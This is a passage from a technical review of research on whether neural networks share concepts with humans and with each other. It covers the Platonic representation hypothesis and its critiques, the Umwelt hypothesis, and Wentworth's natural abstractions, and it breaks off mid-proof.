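Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the method to VGG-16, an image classifier. The network can't answer questions, so they simulated its choices. For each triplet of photographs, they took the activations from the second-to-last layer, found the pair with the largest product, and counted the remaining photograph as the odd one out. The 20 million simulated choices over 24,102 photographs yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from the human data.

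Two experts then labelled each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic or mixed, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as "food-related". VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed ones, such as "green" or "green and organic", and so did four other networks. This visual bias was smaller in CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions. GPT-3.5's dimensions were more semantic than people's, as expected of a model that learned from text.

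VGG-16's similarity scores for pairs of images correlated with people's at 0.55 overall, and the best-matched dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. But the network's "animal" dimension, though matched to a human one, gave very low weights to some photographs of animals and high weights to cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. They found many triplets of images on which people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions.

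### Retraining models to match people

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to correct such differences. They suspected that vision models handle fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. People group dogs and fish together as animals, although they look quite different. One standard classifier, however, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background.

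Collecting enough human judgements to retrain a large model would be expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first built a "teacher" from an existing vision model. They transformed each of its activations x into

x′ = Wx + b

and chose W and b so that the new distances reproduced people's odd-one-out choices. This stretches and mixes the model's existing numbers, much as multiplying the first number by five did in the example with the car. The teacher then matched 61.7% of human choices it had not trained on. Chance is 33.3%, and because people often disagree about a triplet, even a perfect model could reach only about 66.7%, a limit known as the noise ceiling. A linear change can't add information that the activations lack, so the teacher must already have encoded most of the distinctions people used.

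The teacher then judged a large number of new triplets, each with two photographs from one broad group and one from another. Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned other models, the "students", to reproduce its probabilities. For each triplet the penalty was

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each of the three choices and q is the student's. If the teacher gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the student gives one third to each, the penalty is about 0.20. It falls to zero when the two agree, so a student learns which triplets are hard as well as which answer is likeliest.

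To test the student models, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people at three levels of abstraction. They scored each model by how often it matched the majority's choice, and each person by how often they matched the majority of the other people.

| Kind of triplet | Models before | Models after | One person against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
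| Three things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Broad comparisons improved most, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had predicted. The retrained models exceeded the human score there, which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad comparisons, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, so adding language had not closed the gap with people.

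Retraining also helped with ordinary tasks. When the models classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues still doubt that a perfect match is always desirable, since human judgements contain errors and contradictions and may vary between cultures.

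### Compression and typicality

Categories save effort by discarding detail. Calling both a robin and a penguin "bird", for example, loses the difference between them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and more than 40 language models balance saving effort against keeping detail. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. The method needs access to a model's vectors, so the study covered only open models, not GPT-5 or Claude.

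They first used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored the overlap between these groups and the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. In OLMo-7B, most of the agreement appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

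The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so "robin" should lie closer than "penguin" to "bird" if a model's vectors reflect typicality. In the vectors that models look up for each token, the correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models built to generate text. Typicality was reflected even less in the layers that best separated categories. But this test measures only distances between vectors, and Qwen2-VL's results showed that a model's answers can be closer to people's than its internal distances are.

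To measure the trade-off itself, Shani and colleagues gave each grouping a cost:

L = I(X;C) + β · D

The first term measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they are in two groups of four, and 3 bits if each is in its own group. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Shani and colleagues set β, the relative weight of the two terms, to 1. A low total means few, compact groups. They found that the models' groupings always had lower totals than the human categories, and concluded that language models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

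The measure does not fully support that conclusion. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 1, sparrow at 2, penguin at 7 and salmon at 8.

| Grouping | I(X;C) | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: robin, sparrow, penguin / salmon | 0.81 | 5.17 | 5.98 |
| k-means: robin, sparrow / penguin, salmon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The k-means algorithm chooses groups to minimize D, which is also part of the score. The human grouping looks wasteful because the score uses the model's distances. In a person's mental space, the three birds might lie close together. The lower score therefore shows that the model arranges the animals differently, but it doesn't show that people compress less. The results on categories and typicality don't depend on this score, so the criticism doesn't affect them.

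### How much people differ from each other

Most of these studies compare a model with an average person, who may not resemble any real person. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each participant judged 36 pairs for one animal or one politician, and saw every pair twice. Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two participants chosen at random agreed only about half the time. The disagreement therefore mostly reflected stable differences between people rather than careless answers.

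Marti and colleagues then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that adds a group only if the data justify it. With samples of up to 100 people per word, they found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician. A sample will miss rare versions, so they borrowed an estimator that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its simple form it is

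S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁² / (2f₂)

where S_obs is the number of versions observed among n people, f₁ is the number held by exactly one person, and f₂ the number held by exactly two. If 100 people show 12 versions, of which four have one holder and two have two, the estimate is about 16. Marti and colleagues conclude that at least ten to thirty versions exist even for common nouns. The participants mostly didn't know this. They also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer, and their guesses were too high.

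Languages add further variation. Russian has two everyday words for blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, found that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the shades had different names than when they had the same name.

A model that departs from the average may still be within the range of human variation. To establish that its concepts are foreign, a study has to show that the model differs from people more than they differ from each other. One way to check this is the noise ceiling. Bosch and colleagues note that models rarely reach it, so they miss something that people share. But the ceiling can't show whether a model resembles a particular group of people, and a model can match the majority better than most individuals do without having any one person's concepts.

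### What equal judgements leave open

Two systems can judge similarity in the same way and still work differently. *Avoiding Conflict* points out that people who give matching answers on similarity tasks may not have identical concepts. The same is true of networks, partly because RSA compares distances between activations rather than the activations themselves. Rotating all four of the model's points in the first example about the origin would change every activation but none of the distances, so the RSA score would stay the same. RSA also doesn't measure what later layers do with those activations.

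Agreement on familiar items need not extend to new ones. Suppose one system judges things by whether they are alive and another by whether they have four legs and a face. Given a dog, a wolf, a cat and a car, both group the animals together and leave the car out, so they agree about all six pairs. But the first would group a robot dog with the car, and the second with the animals. Testing more everyday objects might never reveal the difference, because being alive and looking like an animal usually go together. People also disagree with each other more about unusual cases. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who varied the height and width of drawn vessels and found that people disagreed more about whether something was a cup or a bowl when its shape was atypical.

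These tests also begin with objects and categories that people chose, so they can miss distinctions that only the model makes. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried to find a model's own categories. They trained a probe only to decide whether a phrase was a named entity, such as a person, place, date or number, but had it sort the phrases into 32 unlabelled classes to do so. The probe put people in separate classes when it used ELMo, an early language model, but grouped them with countries and nationalities when it used BERT. With both models, it grouped numbers up to about seven with words like "first" and "second" and put larger numbers elsewhere, although it was not trained to make that division.

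## Whether different models arrive at the same representation

The methods used to compare a model with people can also compare two models. In the mid-2010s, researchers began comparing networks this way and found that networks with different designs often represented the same things in similar, though far from identical, ways. A few studies also found that stronger networks resembled each other more than weaker ones did. If that trend continued, ontology mismatch between AI systems would shrink as they improved. Mismatch with people might shrink too, if the models converged on representations close to human concepts.

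### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. This model represents how likely events in the world are and how likely they are to occur together. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. The networks correspond to the prisoners, and images, text and other data correspond to the shadows.

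They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **More tasks.** Many representations are good enough to tell cats from dogs. Far fewer are also good enough to judge distances, read signs and predict what will happen next, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.
- **Greater capacity.** If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it. Two small networks may end up with different approximations.
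- **A bias towards simplicity.** A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to produce simple fits. Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows with size.

These causes apply to general-purpose systems. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a system built only to keep a car in its lane might do best with shortcuts that no other system shares.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence can be proved. The world is a series of events. Each event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either. A network sees only the images and learns to distinguish pairs that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. This is a form of contrastive learning, and it pushes the inner product of two images' vectors towards

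log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

plus a constant. P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are their overall probabilities. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose beaches make up 10% of all observations, parasols another 10%, and 5% of nearby pairs are a beach followed by a parasol. If the two were unrelated, the share would be 1%, so their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Each image corresponds to one event and so does each sentence, which means that the probabilities are the same for both. A network that sees only sentences therefore arrives at the same inner products.

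Colour is a real example that comes close to this. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occurred near each other in photographs. This arrangement roughly matched the one in language models trained on text, and both resembled the layout of human colour perception.

Different kinds of data usually share only some of their information. A caption leaves out much of what its picture shows, and no picture expresses the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore expect the hypothesis to need a more careful version, in which the information that two kinds of data share limits how closely models can agree.

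### Two ways to score agreement

The main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The researchers gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether pictures that were close together in a vision model had captions that were close together in a language model.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures this overlap. For each item i, let A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the first model and B(i) its k nearest neighbours in the second. Over n items, the score is

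m = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If the two pictures nearest to a dog are a wolf and a cat, and the two captions nearest to the dog's caption describe a cat and a bone, the dog contributes ½.

Huh and colleagues set k to 10. If the two models had nothing in common, each neighbour in one list would appear in the other with probability k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. The vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA score 0.135, so on average they share 1.35 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

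Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items into account, including distant ones. Let X be a table with a row for each item and a column for each number in the first model's activations, and let Y be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The table XᵀY records how strongly each number in one model rises and falls with each number in the other. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one model's activations are rotated or uniformly enlarged. If every activation were a single number, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two models.

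Huh and colleagues preferred the neighbour score because CKA showed only a weak trend. They argued that when comparing two models, the exact similarity between each model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision models, as measured by the neighbour score. More detailed captions also raised the agreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks resembled each other more than weaker ones did. But the highest score between vision and language models was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

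### How width and depth inflate the scores

A similarity score needs a baseline, because even unrelated networks can seem to agree. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this baseline rises with a network's width (the number of values in each activation) and depth (the number of layers). Larger networks could therefore appear to converge even if they did not.

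**Width.** Suppose two networks are unrelated, and every value in their activations is random, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Take one value from each network, a and b, and calculate their covariance over n items:

c = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (n − 1)

On average c is zero, but CKA uses its square, and squares cannot cancel out. For fixed values of b, the average square of the sum is Σ(bᵢ − b̄)², which is itself n − 1 on average. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives an average of 1/(n − 1) for c². If the activations have d_x values in one network and d_y in the other, there are d_x · d_y such covariances, so the expected total is

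E‖C‖² = d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

where C is the table of all the covariances. Gröger and colleagues call this the null interaction energy.

CKA divides this total by how similar each network is to itself. For two unrelated networks of width d, the result is roughly d/n when d is much smaller than the number of items, n. With 1,024 items, they would score about 0.01 at a width of 10 and about 0.1 at a width of 100. The approximation fails for much wider networks, but the score keeps rising towards 1. In the models from the original experiment, the ratio of width to items ranged from 0.19 to 8. The neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

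**Depth.** Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 12 × 32 = 384 pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of exceeding some threshold by luck, and the pairs were independent, 20 pairs would already have a 64% chance of producing at least one such score. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect, but it still grows with depth. For M pairs, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum for unrelated networks is at most

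μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average score, σ bounds how widely the scores vary around it, and C is a constant.

They correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture is matched with a random one. They use the same shuffle in every layer and repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After 200 shuffles, they set a cut-off τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

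s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17. A score no higher than the cut-off becomes zero, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models and the same 1,024 items. For each measure, they calculated how strongly a language model's ability correlated with its agreement with the vision models.

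| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | the ten nearest items | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in overall geometry therefore shrank by about half on this count, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase with model size in the corrected CKA scores. The trend in shared neighbours remained after correction. They also tested a version of CKA sensitive mainly to small distances and found no agreement after correction. For example, two models may both place a wolf, a fox and a cat nearest to a dog without agreeing on how far away each one is.

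They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, because models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but models can share neighbours without sharing their overall geometry. They found the same pattern in models trained on video, though only the larger video models showed a clear trend in shared neighbours.

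### Enlarging the comparison set

However, it is unclear how local those neighbourhoods are. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are about 1% of the set. In a set this small, the nearest picture to a car may be some other vehicle because there is nothing closer, and it will be the nearest neighbour in both models. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

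In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by looking for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections.

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| The nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

At a score of 0.008, a picture and its caption share 0.08 of their ten neighbours on average, or one for every 12 or 13 pictures. This is still far above the score expected by chance, now less than one in a million, so the two models have something in common. But models with the same representation would agree about close neighbours as well as distant ones.

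Large collections do not always lower the score this much. Under the same conditions, pairs of models in the same modality kept scores of roughly 0.35 to 0.62. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, but others were vision models with different training, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. Scores between vision and language models still fell when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers for each collection, corrected for chance by shuffling, or tried other models. They also had Google's Gemini write captions of around 500 words for a million pictures, which raised the scores but did not prevent the decline.

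The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection to always include the nearest 1% of items. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original experiment measured agreement about broad categories. They interpret the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction the same way, because shuffling captions changes the baseline but not the size of the neighbourhoods. On this view, the "local" neighbourhoods are coarse regions that contain, say, vehicles or animals. Agreement about such regions is still a real finding, because the vision model learned them without any text.

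The gap between vision and language models might arise only because captions leave things out, as Huh and colleagues had anticipated. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having Gemini describe ImageNet photographs at increasing length. Agreement between vision and language models rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. The language models agreed closely with each other at every length, so long captions had not simply confused them. But a longer caption may repeat information instead of adding more, so the plateau doesn't prove that no text could close the gap.

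The size of the gap depended on the measure. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the level between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA, which correlates the two models' distances between inputs. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which activations vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the RSA score between vision and language was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they restored the other directions, while scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models barely fell. The weaker directions therefore contain details that vision models arrange in one way and language models in another.

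Some of the figures fit less neatly with the idea that vision and language models agree on coarse distinctions but disagree on fine ones. When the researchers compared photographs only within the same ImageNet class, vision and language models agreed 77–85% as well as vision models did with each other. When they compared only the averages of whole classes, vision and language models scored 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 scored by the weakest pair of vision models. By this measure, the gap was roughly as large between classes as within them.

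Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether stronger models still move closer to vision models. On benchmarks of science questions, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, newer models' agreement with vision levelled off. The earlier trend partly continued on HellaSwag and WikiText, which are closer to ordinary text prediction. The test held the vision model fixed, which may have limited the scores, but agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2. Even among the original language models, the trend was much weaker when the researchers looked for ten nearest neighbours among a million items.

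Huh and colleagues' responses to these criticisms are known mainly from other people's accounts. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where Brbić works, reports that her team contacted them before publishing. Brbić called their response "very constructive". Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, for discussing their disagreements openly.

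Isola defended the general approach in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), saying that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals" and that differences between models explain less than what they share. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* who has advised three of the four original authors, objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. Isola's argument is a reason to study what models share, but it doesn't establish how much they share.

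### Translating between text models

The evidence for shared structure is stronger when both models work with text. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which search software uses to find related documents. Two such models may give the same text completely different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without training on pairs of vectors for the same text.

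Small networks called adapters convert each model's vectors into a common form, and a shared network maps them into a single space. In that space, the two models' vectors for the same text nearly coincide, even if they were far apart originally. The method can then convert a vector from this space into one like those the other model produces.

In one test, the researchers translated vectors into those of a model called GTR. They divided 65,536 texts into batches of 8,192, and 99% of the translations were closer to the correct text's vector than to any other in the batch. The average cosine similarity between the translations and the correct vectors was 0.80, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. A standard matching method reached 0.70 but almost never picked out the right text, so vectors can be fairly similar overall without matching in the details that distinguish one text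 from another.

Picking one text out of thousands requires much more than agreement about broad categories. This fits the high scores Koepke and colleagues found for models in the same modality. However, the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, which made translation easier. Koepke and colleagues note that matching images to text without paired examples has worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories.

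Translation also creates a security risk. In *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, SE Gyges gives the example of a thief who steals the stored vectors of a company's confidential documents but not the model that produced them. The thief could translate the vectors into those of another model and use that model to learn what the documents are about.

### Models of matter and of changing scenes

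Most of the models in these experiments learned from human language or from photographs taken by people, but scientific models learn from other kinds of data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models on five datasets of molecules, materials and proteins. Some received strings of characters that encode a molecule's structure, others the positions of atoms in three dimensions, and others protein sequences or ordinary language. The study found significant alignment between the models' representations despite their different inputs, tasks and architectures.

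This extends the evidence beyond everyday objects. But a molecule's string and its atomic coordinates describe the same structure much more completely than a caption describes a photograph, so they come closer to the one-to-one match that Huh and colleagues assume in their idealised world. This favours convergence, so agreement between scientific models does not show that a language model and a vision model should agree as closely.

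*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies models that predict how a visual scene will change. It proposes that these models converge because they need to make consistent predictions, and a model that represents a scene badly will predict its future badly. The experiments support the hypothesis for models learning the same environment, with limits that depended on architecture.

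### Similar representations, different answers

Two models can also represent a problem similarly and answer it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 problems testing mathematics, science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. For each model, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether it would answer correctly, then divided the model at the first layer where a probe did better than chance. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

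Usama and Chang conclude that the models process questions similarly but reason differently. But the later layers also prepare the next token, and the models had different vocabularies and training. Two models might reach the same conclusion by similar steps and still diverge as they turn it into words. The drop in similarity shows that models can agree in earlier layers and still differ at the output, but it doesn't establish that different reasoning is the cause.

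Usama and Chang found that models were more alike overall on problems that few models solved than on those that most solved. CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones, and the neighbour score was 0.645 and 0.584 respectively. This counts against the idea that models converge because they are learning the truth, since they should then be most alike where they succeed. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they had not tested this explanation.

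The control experiment makes the CKA scores hard to interpret. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained networks scored 0.612. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from shared architecture and inputs. The comparison by difficulty also used only about 200 problems in each group, far fewer than the number of values in a typical activation, and the width effect is strongest when there are so few problems relative to values.

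### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

The Platonic hypothesis explains agreement by the world that all models are trying to capture. Bosch and colleagues explain it by the circumstances in which the models develop. Under their Umwelt representation hypothesis, a system's representations depend on constraints such as its senses, its possible actions, its goals and its resources. Systems agree where these constraints overlap. The two hypotheses lead to different expectations:

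| | Platonic hypothesis | Umwelt representation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of agreement | One world behind all the data | Overlapping data, senses, goals and designs |
| Remaining differences | Mostly noise or incomplete learning | Often systematic and useful |
| Effect of more data and capacity | General-purpose models become more alike | Differences persist where constraints differ |
| Models with very different constraints | They approach the same representation as they improve | They form separate clusters |

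Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations could be universal. For example, sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid object that blocks the way, so any animal that moves around might represent such objects. But they see no reason for everything else to converge. High-resolution vision requires energy and time, and an animal escaping from a predator may do better with a fast, blurred image. They argue that giving a bee a larger brain and more data would not give it human representations.

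They also point out that the networks in most studies have much in common with people. Photographers choose what to put in a picture, and people choose the categories that image classifiers learn. The architectures often borrow from human vision too, for instance by processing small parts of an image before combining them. Researchers may therefore have mistaken one cluster of systems suited to human purposes for a universal standard. Huh and colleagues mention a similar possibility in their paper's limitations, since developers often try to make models think like people and design them for the same kinds of computer hardware.

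The mantis shrimp has sixteen types of light receptor where people have three, and migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. These differences are adaptations rather than noise, but they do not settle whether different models arrive at the same representation. Huh and colleagues accept that systems with different senses may be unable to converge fully because they receive different information.

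The results of Koepke and colleagues are more informative because they show that differences between networks follow modality, as the Umwelt hypothesis predicts. Language models from different families agreed at 0.94–0.98 on the fine ordering of captions within a class, and vision models also agreed closely with each other. If the differences were mostly noise, two vision models should differ from each other as haphazardly as a vision model and a language model do. Koepke and colleagues themselves describe vision and language as having distinct Umwelten that overlap in their coarse structure.

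A weakness of the Umwelt hypothesis is that its defenders could explain any result afterwards, by attributing agreement between models to shared constraints and disagreement to different ones. An experiment could count against it only if researchers specified in advance which constraints matter. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on data, goals and designs much further from human ones, such as those based on smell or echolocation, and then checking which networks form clusters. If these networks approached the same representations as ordinary ones while their constraints remained different, that would favour the Platonic hypothesis. Separate clusters that persisted as the networks grew would favour the Umwelt hypothesis.

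### Whether agreement reveals a single reality

Even perfect agreement between models would not show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor described and named in 1987. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a person sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also causes it. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake. To say that the person mistook a horse for a dog, a theory needs another way to determine that the state represents dogs.

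The same problem applies to networks. Two models might have similar activations for the same pictures because both respond to dogs, to fur, or to the way people usually photograph dogs. CKA and the neighbour score compare patterns of similarity, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. Landau and Keren therefore argue that the evidence supports the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

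*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to the reality Huh and colleagues describe, because that reality is not itself a representation. This objection applies mainly to their wording. In their idealised world, the networks converge on a definite set of inner products, given by PMI, and these represent some of the statistics of events.

*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but rejects the Platonic interpretation. PMI measures how often observations occur together, and the formula doesn't require ideal forms behind them. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to argue that people connect words with things through shared practices, such as naming, sorting and using them, and that the physical world limits which practices work. On this view, the structure that models share would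 change if those practices changed.

The researchers who proposed the hypothesis may agree with some of this. According to SE Gyges, one of them said that the name referred to Plato's cave and was not meant to "advocate wholesale, unelaborated Platonism". But they also relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer and closer to the truth. Bosch and colleagues contrast this kind of realism with pragmatism, which judges a model of the world by how useful it is. They give the example of a hunting tiger, which needs to represent where its prey is, not every particle in the scene. A pragmatist can explain agreement between vision and language models by the similar demands on them, without supposing that either has found the one correct way to divide up the world.

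Landau and Keren think research could make some progress in determining what a network represents. They draw on theories in which a state's content depends partly on what the rest of the system uses it for. Applying these theories to a network would mean tracing which later components use an activation and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task.

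## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its mathematics

Measurements of similarity show how far existing networks agree, but not why they agree or whether later systems will. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has proposed an explanation that covers people as well as networks. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world favours certain high-level concepts, so many kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. An abstraction in this sense is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

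- Most details of a system make no predictable difference far away, so a short summary contains nearly everything that matters at a distance.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries.

Some of the claims could be true while others are false. For example, the world might have good summaries that people have never noticed, and a machine might learn some of those instead of the ones people use.

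### Temperature as a summary

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Suppose someone knows a good deal about the molecules at one end of a sealed box and wants to predict what a thermometer at the other end will read in an hour. Every collision magnifies any small error in a molecule's position, so that knowledge soon becomes useless. Collisions also pass energy from one molecule to another, but they don't change the total, so the average energy still matters an hour later. Temperature measures that average. A much more intelligent predictor would also have to use temperature, or something equivalent, even if it knew twice as much about the molecules, unless it could simulate them almost perfectly.

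Wentworth's telephone theorem describes the same process for a message that passes down a chain. Each link receives only what the previous one passed on, so the amount of information about the original message can never grow and must eventually level off. Whatever information survives indefinitely has to pass from link to link almost without error. If each link miscopies a yes-or-no message 1% of the time, the first copy carries 0.92 bits of information about the original and the hundredth carries only about 0.013.

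The gas is an unusually simple case. No law of physics conserves the width of a window or the species of a tree, and neither object is in equilibrium with its surroundings. The hypothesis requires such properties to still behave enough like temperature for the same reasoning to apply.

### Same predictions, different explanations

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure of translating a concept into another agent's terms. Their agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and give every possible outcome the same probability:

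P(x₁, x₂ | Alice's model) = P(x₁, x₂ | Bob's model)

Two minds that make the same predictions may still explain what they see with different latent variables. Suppose Alice and Bob watch tosses of a coin. Alice believes the coin has a fixed probability of heads, p, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Bob has no concept of bias. He believes that after h heads in n tosses, the next toss comes up heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). For two heads in a row, Bob multiplies ½ by ⅔ and gets ⅓, and Alice gets ⅓ by averaging p² over all possible values of p. They assign the same probability to every sequence, so no number of tosses could show which of them is right. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, and it seems to rule out any guarantee that two minds share concepts.

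Wentworth and Lorell recover a guarantee by adding two conditions. The first is mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates between the two observations if they are independent of each other once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of tosses, the bias mediates between them, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. Bob's latent variable also mediates between them. It is the number of heads in the first batch, which is all his rule uses from that batch to predict the next.

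The second condition is redundancy. A latent variable is redundant if each observation is enough to recover it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, many small patches each show the colour of the frame. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For two halves of a box of gas, the conditions rule out different candidates:

| Candidate | Mediates between the halves? | Recoverable from each half? |
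|---|---|---|
| Position and speed of every molecule in the left half | yes | no |
| Whether the gas is warmer than 20°C | no | yes, except very near 20°C |
| Temperature | yes, nearly | yes, nearly |

The molecules' positions and speeds contain too much information, because they can't be determined from the right half of the gas alone. Knowing only whether the gas is warmer than 20°C leaves out some of what the halves share, since two halves at 35°C have that specific temperature in common.

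### Why the translation works

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but for two observations a short argument is enough:

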